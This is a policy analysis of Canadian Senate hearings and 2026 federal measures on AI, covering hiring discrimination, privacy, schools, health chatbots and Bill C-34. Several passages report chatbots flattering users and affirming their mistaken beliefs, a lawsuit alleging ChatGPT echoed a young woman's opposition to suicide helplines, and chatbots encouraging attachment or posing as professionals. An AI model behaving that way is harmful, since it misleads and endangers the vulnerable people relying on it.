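Suppose group B is a racialized minority, and one of its 328 rejected applicants wants to complain about the bank. The Act allows any individual or group to complain if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has discriminated. A union or community organization can file on her behalf, although the Canadian Human Rights Commission may refuse to deal with the case unless she consents.

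Her first problem is finding reasonable grounds. She knows she was qualified and the bank turned her down, but she doesn't know that software ranked her or who got an interview. She can use the federal privacy law, PIPEDA, to ask for her own score, but one score can't show a pattern among 1,000 people.

The one-year time limit starts when the bank rejects her, not when she finds out why. If a journalist exposes the program 18 months later, she must persuade the commission to accept a late complaint. She could also argue that the discrimination is continuing because the bank is still using the program.

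At the screening stage, the commission can refuse a complaint that is trivial or outside federal jurisdiction, and it can tell a unionized employee to use the grievance process first. Otherwise it may try mediation, investigate, and either dismiss the case or ask the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal to hear it. If the commission dismisses the case, the complainant has 30 days to ask the Federal Court to review the dismissal.

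An investigator can demand documents from the bank, but has to know to ask for the selection rates, the details the program used and the version that was running that day. Teresa Scassa of the University of Ottawa told the senators that algorithmic discrimination will be complex to investigate and establish. She said human rights commissions seriously need more resources for this work, and possibly changes to their legislation.

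At the tribunal, the applicant must show that three things are more likely than not:

- she has a characteristic that the Act protects, in this case race
- she suffered a disadvantage
- the characteristic was a factor in the disadvantage

The first two are easy to prove. To prove the third, she would ideally show that the program favoured certain neighbourhoods, that few members of her group live there, and that she doesn't either. She need not prove that race was the only factor. But if she can show only the overall gap, the bank can say the other applicants were stronger.

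The bank may never have calculated the gap. The Employment Equity Act requires federally regulated employers with at least 100 employees to collect data on women, Indigenous people, people with disabilities and visible minorities among their staff. It doesn't require them to collect this data on all applicants, so the bank may not know how many people from each group its software rejected.

If she proves her case, the bank has to justify the practice. Under *Meiorin*, it must show that it adopted the standard for a purpose connected to the job, that it honestly believed the standard was necessary, and that the standard is in fact necessary. To prove the last point, it must show that it couldn't accommodate people like her without undue hardship, considering health, safety and cost. The neighbourhood preference should fail this test, because if the bank wants people who will stay, it can look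 for evidence of that in each application. If secrecy keeps the bank from explaining its program, the bank will also struggle to show that it needs the program.

The Act gives her a decent case if she can reach the tribunal with evidence. A hidden system hurts her chances earlier, when she decides whether to complain and the commission decides whether to continue with the complaint.

Senator Kristopher Wells asked who should be legally responsible when AI discriminates in hiring. Under current law, an employer is responsible for its hiring practices even if it bought the software, but the vendor's responsibility is less clear. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability in more than 100 applications. Workday denies discriminating. In May 2025, a federal judge let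 the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country.

A case like Mobley's can challenge one program used by many employers, which is hard to do with a complaint against a single bank. Scassa expected class actions to make Canadian companies more careful too, if only because of what they cost to defend. But she called this approach clumsy and expensive, and warned that trade secrets and causation would be major obstacles. It also compensates people only after they have been harmed.

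### Disclosure and audits

Wells told the senators that he had just seen a job advertisement on LinkedIn that said "AI is not used to filter applications." Ontario's new rule requires larger employers to disclose in public postings when they do use AI for this. The disclosure gives an applicant a reason to ask questions, but the rule doesn't require the employer to tell her what the program looks for or how different groups have fared.

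Quebec's rule would help her more. If a business there rejects her through a fully automated process, she can ask what personal information it used and what the main factors behind the decision were. She might learn that her neighbourhood counted against her, but she wouldn't learn the selection rates.

Only someone with access to all the applicants' results can find the gap. Suzie Dunn of Dalhousie University wanted independent assessors to review AI systems regularly, and more often for sensitive uses such as employment. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, wanted independent audits and public reporting of incidents.

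New York City's experience with mandatory audits suggests that an audit law needs a regulator that looks for violations itself. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

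Shelby Austin, the software executive, worried that rules on bias would burden Canadian AI developers more than their foreign competitors, who build most of the leading models. Parliament could largely avoid this by making employers responsible for testing, since a bank would then have to test its hiring software wherever the vendor was based.

### Automated public services

The economist Evelyn Forget described "administrative exclusion", in which people miss out on benefits without being refused. People who lose jobs to AI will depend more on public benefits, and governments increasingly deliver them through online forms and automated checks. Someone who reads poorly, has a cognitive disability or has no stable home may give up before anyone decides their case. This exclusion is hard to detect in approval statistics because a person who never finishes the form doesn't count as a refusal.

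Governments also use software to decide whom to investigate. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the senators about a Swedish system for detecting benefits fraud, which disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners. Sweden discontinued the system in 2025 after the country's privacy authority investigated it. A fraud investigation can delay a payment that someone needs for rent, even if it finds nothing wrong.

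A hidden system can be difficult to contest. In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), officials had sought to cancel the refugee status of two Somali women because their photographs supposedly matched those of two Kenyan students. The women suspected that officials had used facial recognition software, but the government wouldn't disclose how it had compared the photographs. The Federal Court set aside the decision against them. Thomasen told the committee that misidentification may have harmed other immigrants, particularly Black women.

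Karetak-Lindell doubted that automated services would understand northerners. She said human officials already have trouble understanding their needs and cultural ways of doing things, and AI could widen the gap. Austin suggested that communities experiment with building their own AI agents, which they could now instruct in ordinary language. Such agents might help a community organize its work, but they wouldn't change how a federal department assesses an application.

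Many people also lack the internet connection they would need. Mohamad Yaghi of Farm Credit Canada said that 50 per cent of First Nation reserve areas had broadband that met the national standard, compared with 93 per cent of the rest of Canada. An online service with no good alternative by telephone or in person therefore excludes some people before its software makes any decision.

But human service isn't always better. In October 2025 the Auditor General of Canada reported that staff at the Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres accurately answered only 17 per cent of the auditors' general questions about individual taxes. The agency's chatbot, Charlie, got two of six test questions right, while other publicly available AI tools got five right. A better chatbot could help a lot of taxpayers, provided that those who can't use it can still reach a person who knows the answer.

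AI's potential benefit seems clearest in northern health care. Most of Nunavut's 25 communities have no doctor, according to Karetak-Lindell, and a patient's records may be scattered across Ontario, Quebec, Manitoba and Alberta. In the Senate of Canada transcript of 23 February, the federal official Samir Chhabra pointed to VITALL, a project that uses federated learning. This method trains an AI model on records where they are stored, so researchers don't have to copy private files into one database. It could make research on northern patients easier, but it doesn't address the shortage of doctors.

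### False histories and fake images

Senator Mary Jane McCallum, who is First Nations, had searched online that morning for the "second-generation cut-off", a rule under which some First Nations families lose legal status after two generations of parenting with people who don't have it. She said the AI summary at the top of the results drew on government documents about how Ottawa was protecting First Nations and didn't mention the rule's conflict with the Charter. She said AI was "rewriting our history as First Nations".

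She asked who would be accountable for correcting it, and nobody had a good answer. Szilagyi said that AI companies' terms disclaim responsibility for what their models produce, and that the same question can produce a different answer each time. A correction may therefore not last. Dunn wanted people to be able to switch these summaries off and report mistakes.

Thomasen said that technology companies had copied Indigenous knowledge from the internet without consent, including language recordings that communities had collected for their own use. She preferred the approach of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization in New Zealand that built a language model with its community's data and under the community's rules. Scassa thought that First Nations would need far more money and expertise to do this, because they are still establishing control over their data while AI raises new questions.

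Dunn's main concern for women was sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images made without the subject's consent. She cited a 2024 American study that found such images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. Deepfakes affect the right to work as well as privacy, because they make public-facing jobs less attractive to women. Two Canadian courts had recently ruled that the criminal law on intimate images didn't cover altered ones. Bill C-16 proposed to change this.

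### Schools

Emmanuel Zangio, the policy analyst, gave the committee its best testimony on how AI can help a person with a disability. He grew up in a community that depended on welfare, and described himself as a young, Black, dyslexic student in systems "never designed with someone like me in mind". In grade 5 or 6 he couldn't read by himself. His school gave him speech-to-text software, which let him dictate his written work, and he said AI tools had "levelled the playing field".

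Zangio's parents worried that he would never become self-sufficient. He thought the way his teachers used the tools addressed that worry. Because the students didn't always do the writing themselves, the teachers put more effort into teaching discernment and critical thinking, and he credits those lessons with helping his career.

Canada's three-part test for discrimination comes from *Moore v. British Columbia* (2012). Jeffrey Moore was a dyslexic boy whose school district had closed the centre that could have given him intensive help. The Supreme Court treated special education as the way students like him get access to the schooling everyone else receives. By the same reasoning, a blanket ban on AI in classrooms could discriminate if it took away a tool that a dyslexic student needs to read.

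The case is more mixed for other students. Wells, a former educator, asked whether AI tutors could help in classes of 40 or 45. Lie thought they could fill gaps when no teacher was available but not replace teachers. Mark Daley of Western University said that AI gives young people a personal tutor, which only the wealthiest could afford five years ago, but that it can also write their philosophy essays for them.

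Two experiments support both halves of Daley's point. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) tested a carefully designed AI tutor on 194 Harvard physics students, who learned about twice as much with it as in a good class, and in less time. Harvard undergraduates are unusually motivated, so the Turkish result is probably a better guide to what happens when a school simply gives students chatbot accounts.

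Mahtab Laghaei of The Dais proposed a national strategy for AI literacy from kindergarten to grade 12. Young children might discuss why a person has feelings and a refrigerator doesn't, which would prepare them for the idea that a chatbot isn't a person. Grade 12 students might study misinformation. The provinces control the curriculum, but the federal government could pay for programs, as it has for digital skills. Thomasen was less keen on bringing chatbots into schools, because doing so might give the chatbots credibility they don't deserve.

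Lie suggested restricting or even banning AI for the youngest children until researchers understand its effects on their development. Senator Marilou McPhedran replied that well over half of the children covered by Australia's social media ban were getting around it. A ban on AI in kindergartens would be much easier to enforce than a social media ban on teenagers' phones. But any such rule should exempt tools like the one that helped Zangio.

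### Chatbots in place of professionals

Jennifer Pybus of York University told the senators that AI was beginning to do the work of regulated health professionals without being subject to the same rules. Her team surveyed more than 300 Canadians going through menopause. Preliminary results showed that women were using ChatGPT and similar tools to understand their symptoms and manage their mental health. About 6.5 million Canadians have no family doctor, she said, and 70 per cent of women who see one about menopause find the information unhelpful. Some women found the chatbots empowering and liked how polite they were.

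Pybus also cited a survey in which people who used generative AI for their health were five times more likely to experience harm. The survey doesn't prove that the AI caused the harm, because people without a doctor or with a difficult illness may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, which gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users often left out important details or didn't recognize the right answer. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but a high score on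 a medical test doesn't guarantee good advice to a patient.

Szilagyi cited research in which AI systems designed to please users were 40 per cent more likely to affirm a user's mistaken beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. Tracy Luca-Huger of Mentor Canada said that some young people now turn to chatbots for companionship. She thought a chatbot could help them rehearse a job interview, but could deepen their isolation if it replaced people.

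Health information also loses protection outside the clinic. Pybus said the law treats what a woman tells a menopause app much like other consumer data, so a company may use it for advertising or process it abroad. She wanted stronger rules for such data and suggested that governments might offer their own health chatbot with safeguards built in from the start.

Thomasen urged the government to stop accepting the idea that chatbots can be therapists or give legal advice, and to describe them as systems for analysing data. Plainer language would help, but people who can't afford a lawyer or find a doctor will still ask chatbots.

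Senator Paulette Senior, the chair, asked who is liable when AI gives harmful medical advice, since doctors carry insurance for their mistakes. Scassa said that even in a hospital, the liable party might be the hospital, the doctor or the developer. A small British Columbia case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), settles part of the question for companies that put chatbots on their own websites. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay him about $800, including interest and fees.

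## Government policy and other parliamentary reports, June to December 2026

The committee heard its last witnesses on AI on 4 May. Over the next six weeks, the federal government published a national AI strategy and introduced two bills, one on social media and chatbots and one on privacy. These measures address much of what witnesses had said about chatbots and some of their complaints about privacy law. They do much less for people who are rejected for jobs or monitored at work by software.

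### The case for adoption

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June. He said the question was whether AI would "improve the lives of all Canadians or benefit only a few" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) puts adoption first. The government argues that Canadians can't benefit from AI until they use it, and won't use it until they trust it. On this view, safety laws are worth having partly because they speed up adoption. About 8 per cent of Canadian small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI, compared with 18 per cent in France and 26 per cent in Germany. In a survey of 47 countries, Canada ranked 44th on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI.

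The government wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent. The share would have to rise by more than five percentage points a year, about twice the increase businesses were planning for the year to mid-2026. The government also hopes to raise GDP by 3 per cent, which it puts at nearly $200 billion. Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion a year, so 3 per cent is closer to $100 billion, and the larger figure presumably covers more than one year.

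At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, unexpected deaths on a ward fell by 26 per cent after staff began using AI software that warns them when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Patients would suffer if other hospitals avoided such a tool only because they distrusted AI.

But distrust may not be the main reason businesses don't adopt AI. Among those that don't use it, 78 per cent told Statistics Canada they didn't see how it would help with the goods or services they provide. Trust is also a poor test of fairness. If applicants trusted a biased hiring program, a government interested only in adoption would have no reason to fix it, but the applicants would still have a claim under a human rights-based approach.

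The government's spending reflects its emphasis on adoption:

| Selected commitments | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Financing for small businesses that adopt AI | $500 million |
| Regional programs for adopting and commercializing AI | $500 million |
| A first "AI mission", on health outcomes | $200 million |
| Two health data projects | $200 million |
| More capacity for the Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million |
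| AI job matching on the federal Job Bank | $50 million over five years |
| Digital skills for schoolchildren and teachers | $30 million |

The imbalance is somewhat smaller than it looks in the table, because businesses will presumably repay much of the financing and a law against untested hiring software would cost the treasury little.

### What the strategy offers workers

A chart in the strategy lists "entry-level roles shrinking" among the barriers workers face. The government now accepts that these roles are shrinking, which the Statistics Canada results that Samir Chhabra cited to the senators in February had not shown.

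It promises up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031, half of them through the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs. This is close to what Mahtab Laghaei of The Dais had asked for. Over five years, it comes to at most about 18,000 a year, compared with more than 400,000 unemployed people aged 15 to 24 in autumn 2025.

The government also expects adoption to create 250,000 jobs by 2031, although it writes "up to" 250,000 in one place and "over" 250,000 in another. Neither figure shows whether workers will be better off overall, because that also depends on how many jobs AI eliminates. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reported that Conservatives and independent experts found the strategy "very short on details".

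Several promises match requests from the hearings. The government plans to offer AI training through libraries and community organizations, as Emmanuel Zangio had recommended. It will track AI's effects on jobs through the Statistics Canada measurement program that Rosalie Wyonch wanted to see started. It will also promote AI training in the female-dominated sectors most exposed to disruption. For the mid-career workers Evelyn Forget worried about, it has promised only to "assess" existing training with a view to expanding it.

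The government says it wants "pro-worker" AI that augments people's expertise and doesn't displace them. It cites an OECD survey of manufacturing and finance workers in which 80 per cent said AI had improved their performance. The OECD did that survey in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and asked people who had jobs, so the results can't show what happens to graduates who don't get hired.

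The commitments on discrimination are vague. The government acknowledges that AI will make consequential decisions in hiring, lending, health care and public services, and it promises to update laws to protect vulnerable groups from "algorithmic biases". It then lists four actions, none of which would require an employer to test a hiring program: a consumer privacy law, online safety laws, protection for elections, and a continuing review of the Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions' use of personal information.

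The government also plans to certify trustworthy AI products. Certification could help an employer choose a vendor, but a certified program could still discriminate. For example, a certifier who had never seen the Toronto bank's applicants would have missed the effect of favouring certain neighbourhoods.

### Objections to the strategy

On 8 June the chief commissioner of the Canadian Human Rights Commission responded to the strategy with a public statement, *Artificial intelligence should benefit everyone* (2026). The commission has a practical interest in the strategy because it handles complaints about biased software. Teresa Scassa had said that human rights commissions needed more resources for this work, but the strategy's four actions on privacy and safety don't include any.

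The next day, the National Union of Public and General Employees (NUPGE), a federation of public-sector unions, published its objections in *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026). NUPGE complained that the government mentioned new laws without giving dates or details. The government had also written that workers should help shape how their workplaces adopt AI. NUPGE replied that workers can do this best through collective bargaining, but that the strategy contains nothing to strengthen labour law or protect workers from employers who use AI to spy on them.

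NUPGE also wanted public ownership of AI systems and data centres that handle sensitive information. It argued that foreign companies can buy the Canadian companies that own them, and that American law can force a Canadian company with a presence in the United States to hand over data it stores in Canada.

The complaint about dates soon became much weaker, since the government introduced one bill the following day and another five days later. The complaint about labour law is stronger, because neither is a labour bill. Sarah Ryan of CUPE had asked for limits on algorithmic management, and the government could add them to the Canada Labour Code without waiting for the provinces. They would protect the call-centre agent at the Toronto bank but not the one at the supermarket chain, which the Code does not cover.

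### Bill C-34 and chatbots

On 10 June, Culture Minister Marc Miller introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The Government of Canada (2026) said that existing laws deal with harm after it happens, while very little requires online services to prevent it. Witnesses had made a similar point about hiring software, which the bill doesn't cover.

According to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, the bill would regulate chatbots that are open to the public over the internet, converse in a human-like way and can simulate a lasting relationship with a user. The rules would apply to services with more users than a threshold to be set by later regulations, and to any others that cabinet designates. A program that ranks résumés or scores employees doesn't fit this definition.

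Companies that run these chatbots would have to include design features that protect children. They would also need adequate measures against seven kinds of harmful content, such as material that incites violence or induces a child to self-harm. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available at that moment.

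Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick is suing OpenAI over her daughter Alice's death by suicide in Montreal in July 2025. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT first directed Alice to seek help but later echoed her opposition to helplines. No court has tested the allegations. The duty in the bill would apply whenever a user expressed suicidal thoughts, so a company couldn't defend itself by showing that its chatbot had once given good advice.

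The bill also deals with deceptive and manipulative chatbots, which several witnesses had described to the senators.

| Concern at the hearings | What companies would have to do | What the bill would leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People rely on chatbots for health advice | Reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a licensed professional and gives advice people could reasonably rely on | Bad advice from a chatbot that doesn't pose as a professional |
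| Young people use chatbots for companionship | Reduce the risk of manipulative techniques that encourage attachment and may lead to withdrawal from others | Attachment that forms without such techniques |
| Chatbots affirm users' mistaken beliefs | Reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages self-harm or violence, or uses attachment in ways that may disconnect users from reality | Everyday flattery |
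| AI summaries misrepresent First Nations history | Nothing specific | Senator Mary Jane McCallum's question about who must correct them |

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, told the Canadian Press that Ottawa needed to go further to address chatbots that flatter their users. He said companies build chatbots to agree with people because people like it, but this can be dangerous for someone with delusions.

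A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules. If a chatbot kept telling users that it was a registered nurse, for example, a user could report this to the company and make a submission to the Commission, which could investigate and order the company to fix it. The Federal Court could enforce the order. The Commission could also impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. Companies could defend themselves by showing due diligence.

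These powers are much stronger than the federal Privacy Commissioner's. But Osler lists no compensation for users among the bill's remedies, so the courts would still have to decide who is liable for harmful medical advice, a question Senator Paulette Senior raised.

The bill would do more for victims of sexual deepfakes, who were Suzie Dunn's main concern. Social media companies would have 24 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* confirms that this includes deepfakes.

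Cabinet would settle many of the details later, as it would have under AIDA. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) criticized the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations. One MP had claimed that a bill covering them all would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible. According to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*, the digital rights group OpenMedia asked MPs to make the Commission more independent and to build protection for rights into companies' safety plans.

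The House of Commons debated the bill in October and sent it to its heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. Miller testified to a packed room on 1 December (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). The most contentious issue was a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which might take effect before the Commission was ready to exempt platforms with good safeguards.

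MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that, as of 5 December, one day of testimony remained and the heritage committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass the House, but it must then pass the Senate. The Canadian Press reported that the regulator would take 18 months to set up. If the bill became law in spring 2027, the regulator might be ready in autumn 2028.

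### A third attempt at privacy reform

Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June. It is the Liberals' third attempt to update PIPEDA, the private-sector privacy law, according to Karadeglija's *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026) reported that the bill would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data.

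The bill also includes rights concerning automated decisions and fines of up to $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) gives the maximum as $10 million or 3 per cent. Both figures are probably right, since the government's previous privacy bill set a lower maximum for administrative penalties and a higher one for offences.

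Either figure would address Dunn's complaint that PIPEDA "lacks teeth", but the Privacy Commissioner would not enforce the new law. Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* describes a plan for a single regulator to oversee both privacy and online safety. Experts are divided on the plan. Parliament Audit reported Geist's estimate that the law would not take effect until about 2030. The bill was still before Parliament in mid-September.

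The agent at the Toronto bank may therefore wait several years for a privacy regulator that can do more than make recommendations. Even then, the agent at the supermarket chain would probably gain nothing, because their employer is provincially regulated.

### The Social Affairs committee's interim report

On 18 June, three days after the privacy bill, the Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology released *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026). The committee had held six meetings between February and May and heard 29 witnesses. Three of its members, Dawn Arnold, Marilou McPhedran and Paulette Senior, also took part in the human rights committee's hearings.

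The most important of the Social Affairs committee's seven recommendations is that Ottawa "urgently" create a comprehensive legal framework for AI. The committee wants an independent regulator and mandatory testing of AI systems before anyone uses them, with stricter rules for riskier systems. It also wants the framework to follow the precautionary principle, under which a government shouldn't postpone action against serious or irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain.

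Testing in advance would address the main weakness in Canada's human rights law, its dependence on complaints. If the Toronto bank had tested its program on past applicants, it could have found the gap between the two groups before the program rejected anyone. Wyonch and the software executive Shelby Austin would object that broad rules discourage useful experiments. The Social Affairs committee answers by matching the rules to the risk, but its recommendation doesn't specify which systems are risky enough to need testing.

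The Social Affairs committee found that Bill C-34 was largely consistent with its recommendations, but noted that the bill is about chatbots and isn't meant to regulate AI generally. It suggested that a body like the proposed Digital Safety Commission could take on the rest of AI regulation. This would give a rejected job applicant one place to complain, though the Commission's staff would need expertise in employment discrimination as well as online harm.

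The senators warned that if AI became cheaper and more capable than human workers, mass unemployment could follow, and the loss of income could then shrink the tax base that pays for social programs. They didn't forecast that this would happen, and the Canadian figures to 2025 neither confirm nor refute the warning. They made a modest recommendation that Ottawa keep measuring AI's effects, support workers who have to change jobs, and pay for research. The recommendation doesn't mention Employment Insurance, which Forget had called a poor fit for contingent work.

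Other recommendations include a national AI literacy strategy with adequate internet access in every region, respect for Indigenous peoples' rights over their data, and more investment in Canadian computing capacity. The first two match concerns that Mohamad Yaghi and Kristen Thomasen raised with the human rights committee. None of the seven recommendations mentions workplace surveillance, although CUPE had sent the Social Affairs committee a brief. The senators planned to examine AI's effects on work in a later phase of their study.

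### The consultation on AI transparency

In July the government asked the public how to make AI more transparent. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026) lists five topics:

- identifying content that AI has generated
- telling people when they are dealing with an AI system
- publishing information about how systems work and how companies built them
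- reporting serious incidents
- keeping track of AI agents that act on a user's behalf

The consultation ran until 23 September. Its discussion paper puts responsibility on organizations that use AI as well as those that develop it. Canadian HR Reporter took this as a sign that federal disclosure duties for hiring and performance management were coming. If so, employers might have to explain what their software does, what personal data it uses and how people oversee it.

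This would help with the problem Martin Kwan described, where applicants may not know their applications have faced bias. It would also go beyond Ontario's rule on job postings. But telling individual applicants about the software wouldn't reveal a gap between groups, and the five topics include no requirement for employers to look for one.

Incident reporting might fill part of the gap if the government counted a discriminatory hiring program as a serious incident. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, had recommended public reporting of incidents alongside independent audits. The two work best together, since an employer that never audits its program may not know of any discrimination to report.

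The consultation also covers a gap in Bill C-34, which would make social media platforms label some synthetic content but wouldn't require the companies whose AI generates it to do so. The discussion paper concedes that people who want to deceive others can remove invisible watermarks.

### The UK committee's call for an AI law

Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, began studying the same subject in July 2025. It held ten sessions with witnesses and received more than 70 written submissions. On 14 September it published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), in which it asked for a dedicated AI law and a single regulator.

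The committee's reasons are similar to those raised in the Canadian hearings. People often don't know that AI is affecting them, and they can't find out why it produced a particular result. When a system is wrong, it can harm many people quickly. Members of ethnic minorities are at particular risk. The committee's examples include software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, which is very close to what Scassa feared from AI agents.

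The British committee also found that existing laws mostly apply once an organization starts using a system, so they put the burden on users rather than designers. Regulators can't test or block a system before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, but developers don't have to cooperate.

According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the new law should:

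- ban some uses outright, after a public consultation on which ones
- require approval in advance for other high-risk systems
- make everyone in the supply chain check for unacceptable risks to human rights, according to their role
- require organizations to disclose when and how they use AI in ways that could significantly affect people

The committee added that having a "human in the loop" doesn't by itself make human involvement meaningful. Katie Szilagyi had told the Canadian senators the same thing. In AI for All, the Canadian government promises a human in the loop for public services, so it would need to show that officials have the time and information to overrule the software.

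The supply-chain proposal is the most useful for Canada because it answers Senator Kristopher Wells's question about who should be responsible when hiring software discriminates. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that large developers can pass liability to customers who are less able to prevent harm. But vendors and customers should both have to test the software, because a vendor can't see how it will treat a particular bank's applicants, and the bank doesn't know how the vendor trained it.

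Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, claimed that no country had an adequate approach to AI regulation. This seems too sweeping, since the European Union's AI Act already bans some uses and sets special rules for high-risk ones, including hiring. Sobel also wanted proportionate regulation, and his committee argued that strong protection was compatible with economic growth.

The UK government had two months to respond, until mid-November. It had previously focused on AI's benefits for growth, while taking some steps on national security. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, began attending Cabinet in July, and the committee hoped that this higher profile would help the government pursue growth while respecting rights.

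The British model would be harder to apply in Canada. The UK Parliament can pass one AI law that covers employers across the country, but a Canadian regulator with the same powers over hiring and dismissal would need the provinces' cooperation to cover most workplaces.

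## What the December 2026 report found and recommends

The human rights committee published its report seven months after its last hearing on AI. That hearing took place a month before the government released its AI for All strategy, so no witness could tell the senators whether the strategy, or the two bills that followed it, went far enough. This account relies on the report's executive summary and does not cover the recommendations.

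### Jobs and young workers

In the Senate of Canada summary, the committee says AI has "significant potential" to raise productivity, speed up scientific discovery and expand access to knowledge. It calls the net effect on jobs inconclusive. AI could augment workers or displace them, and it "may reduce entry-level employment opportunities for young people".

The committee's "may" is more cautious than the government's strategy, which lists shrinking entry-level roles among the barriers workers face. The committee's wording fits the evidence better, because the clearest signs of a fall in junior hiring come from the United States.

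AI can seriously harm some workers even if its net effect on employment is inconclusive. Suppose it eliminates 50,000 clerical jobs in Canada and creates 50,000 jobs building data centres and software. The net effect is zero, but few of the clerks, most of whom are women, will get the new jobs. Each clerk has an individual right to work, so the government's duty to provide guidance and training doesn't depend on the net change in jobs.

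### Inequality and accountability

The committee also found that AI may deepen the inequalities that marginalized communities already experience, "including anti-Black violence and misogynoir". Kristen Thomasen had used the term "misogynoir" when she discussed facial analysis software. The connection with violence is less obvious, but a false facial recognition match can lead to a wrongful arrest. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after facial recognition software wrongly matched her photograph. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Her arrest is an example of how the harm can happen, but it isn't evidence of how common the harm is in Canada.

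The summary also covers workplace surveillance, algorithmic discrimination, the replacement of trusted professionals and "the absence of meaningful accountability mechanisms". The last phrase fairly describes the position of a rejected applicant who never learns that software ranked her, but it is too strong if it applies to everyone. A bank employee whose employer unjustly dismisses her over a software score can get her job back, and a unionized worker can go to arbitration.

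### The human rights lens

The committee warns that, without a "human rights lens", AI's harms may outweigh its benefits. Nobody can check this by adding up the harms and benefits, because there is no agreed way to weigh a death that hospital software prevents against a job that biased software denies someone.

The warning is also an odd argument for a human rights-based approach, because the case for protecting the applicant doesn't depend on such a total. It may still persuade ministers who think in costs and benefits.

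The Canadian Human Rights Commission had made a more specific proposal in its June response to the national strategy. It wanted human rights impact evaluations before organizations introduce AI in areas such as employment, benefits, housing, health care and policing, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canadian Human Rights Commission urges government to engage diverse communities*.

Such an evaluation could have changed the outcome for applicants to the Toronto bank, but only if the bank knew which group each past applicant belonged to. Parliament would have to address the lack of data on applicants' groups as well as the lack of an evaluation.

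The cost would be small for a bank that hires thousands of people. A trucking company with 20 applicants a year couldn't run a meaningful test, because random variation would hide any bias, so it would have to rely on the vendor's results from other customers. The supermarket chain's applicants would still need Ontario to act.

### A proposed House committee on AI

MPs are considering their own standing committee on AI. On 1 December, Legree (2026) reported in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* that the proposal was attracting interest across party lines.

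Several House of Commons committees have worked on AI. The Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage published *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026) in April. The science committee was holding hearings on AI in February. The industry committee heard from the law professor Michael Geist and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in March. Geist's *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (2026) describes the industry committee as one of several House and Senate committees examining AI.

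The House ethics committee has been studying AI and its regulation under a motion from September 2025. Its chair, Conservative MP John Brassard, complained in April that competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship were keeping the committee from the study, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026).

A dedicated committee would solve the first of Brassard's problems but probably not the second. It could also build expertise that would be useful if the government introduced a general AI bill.

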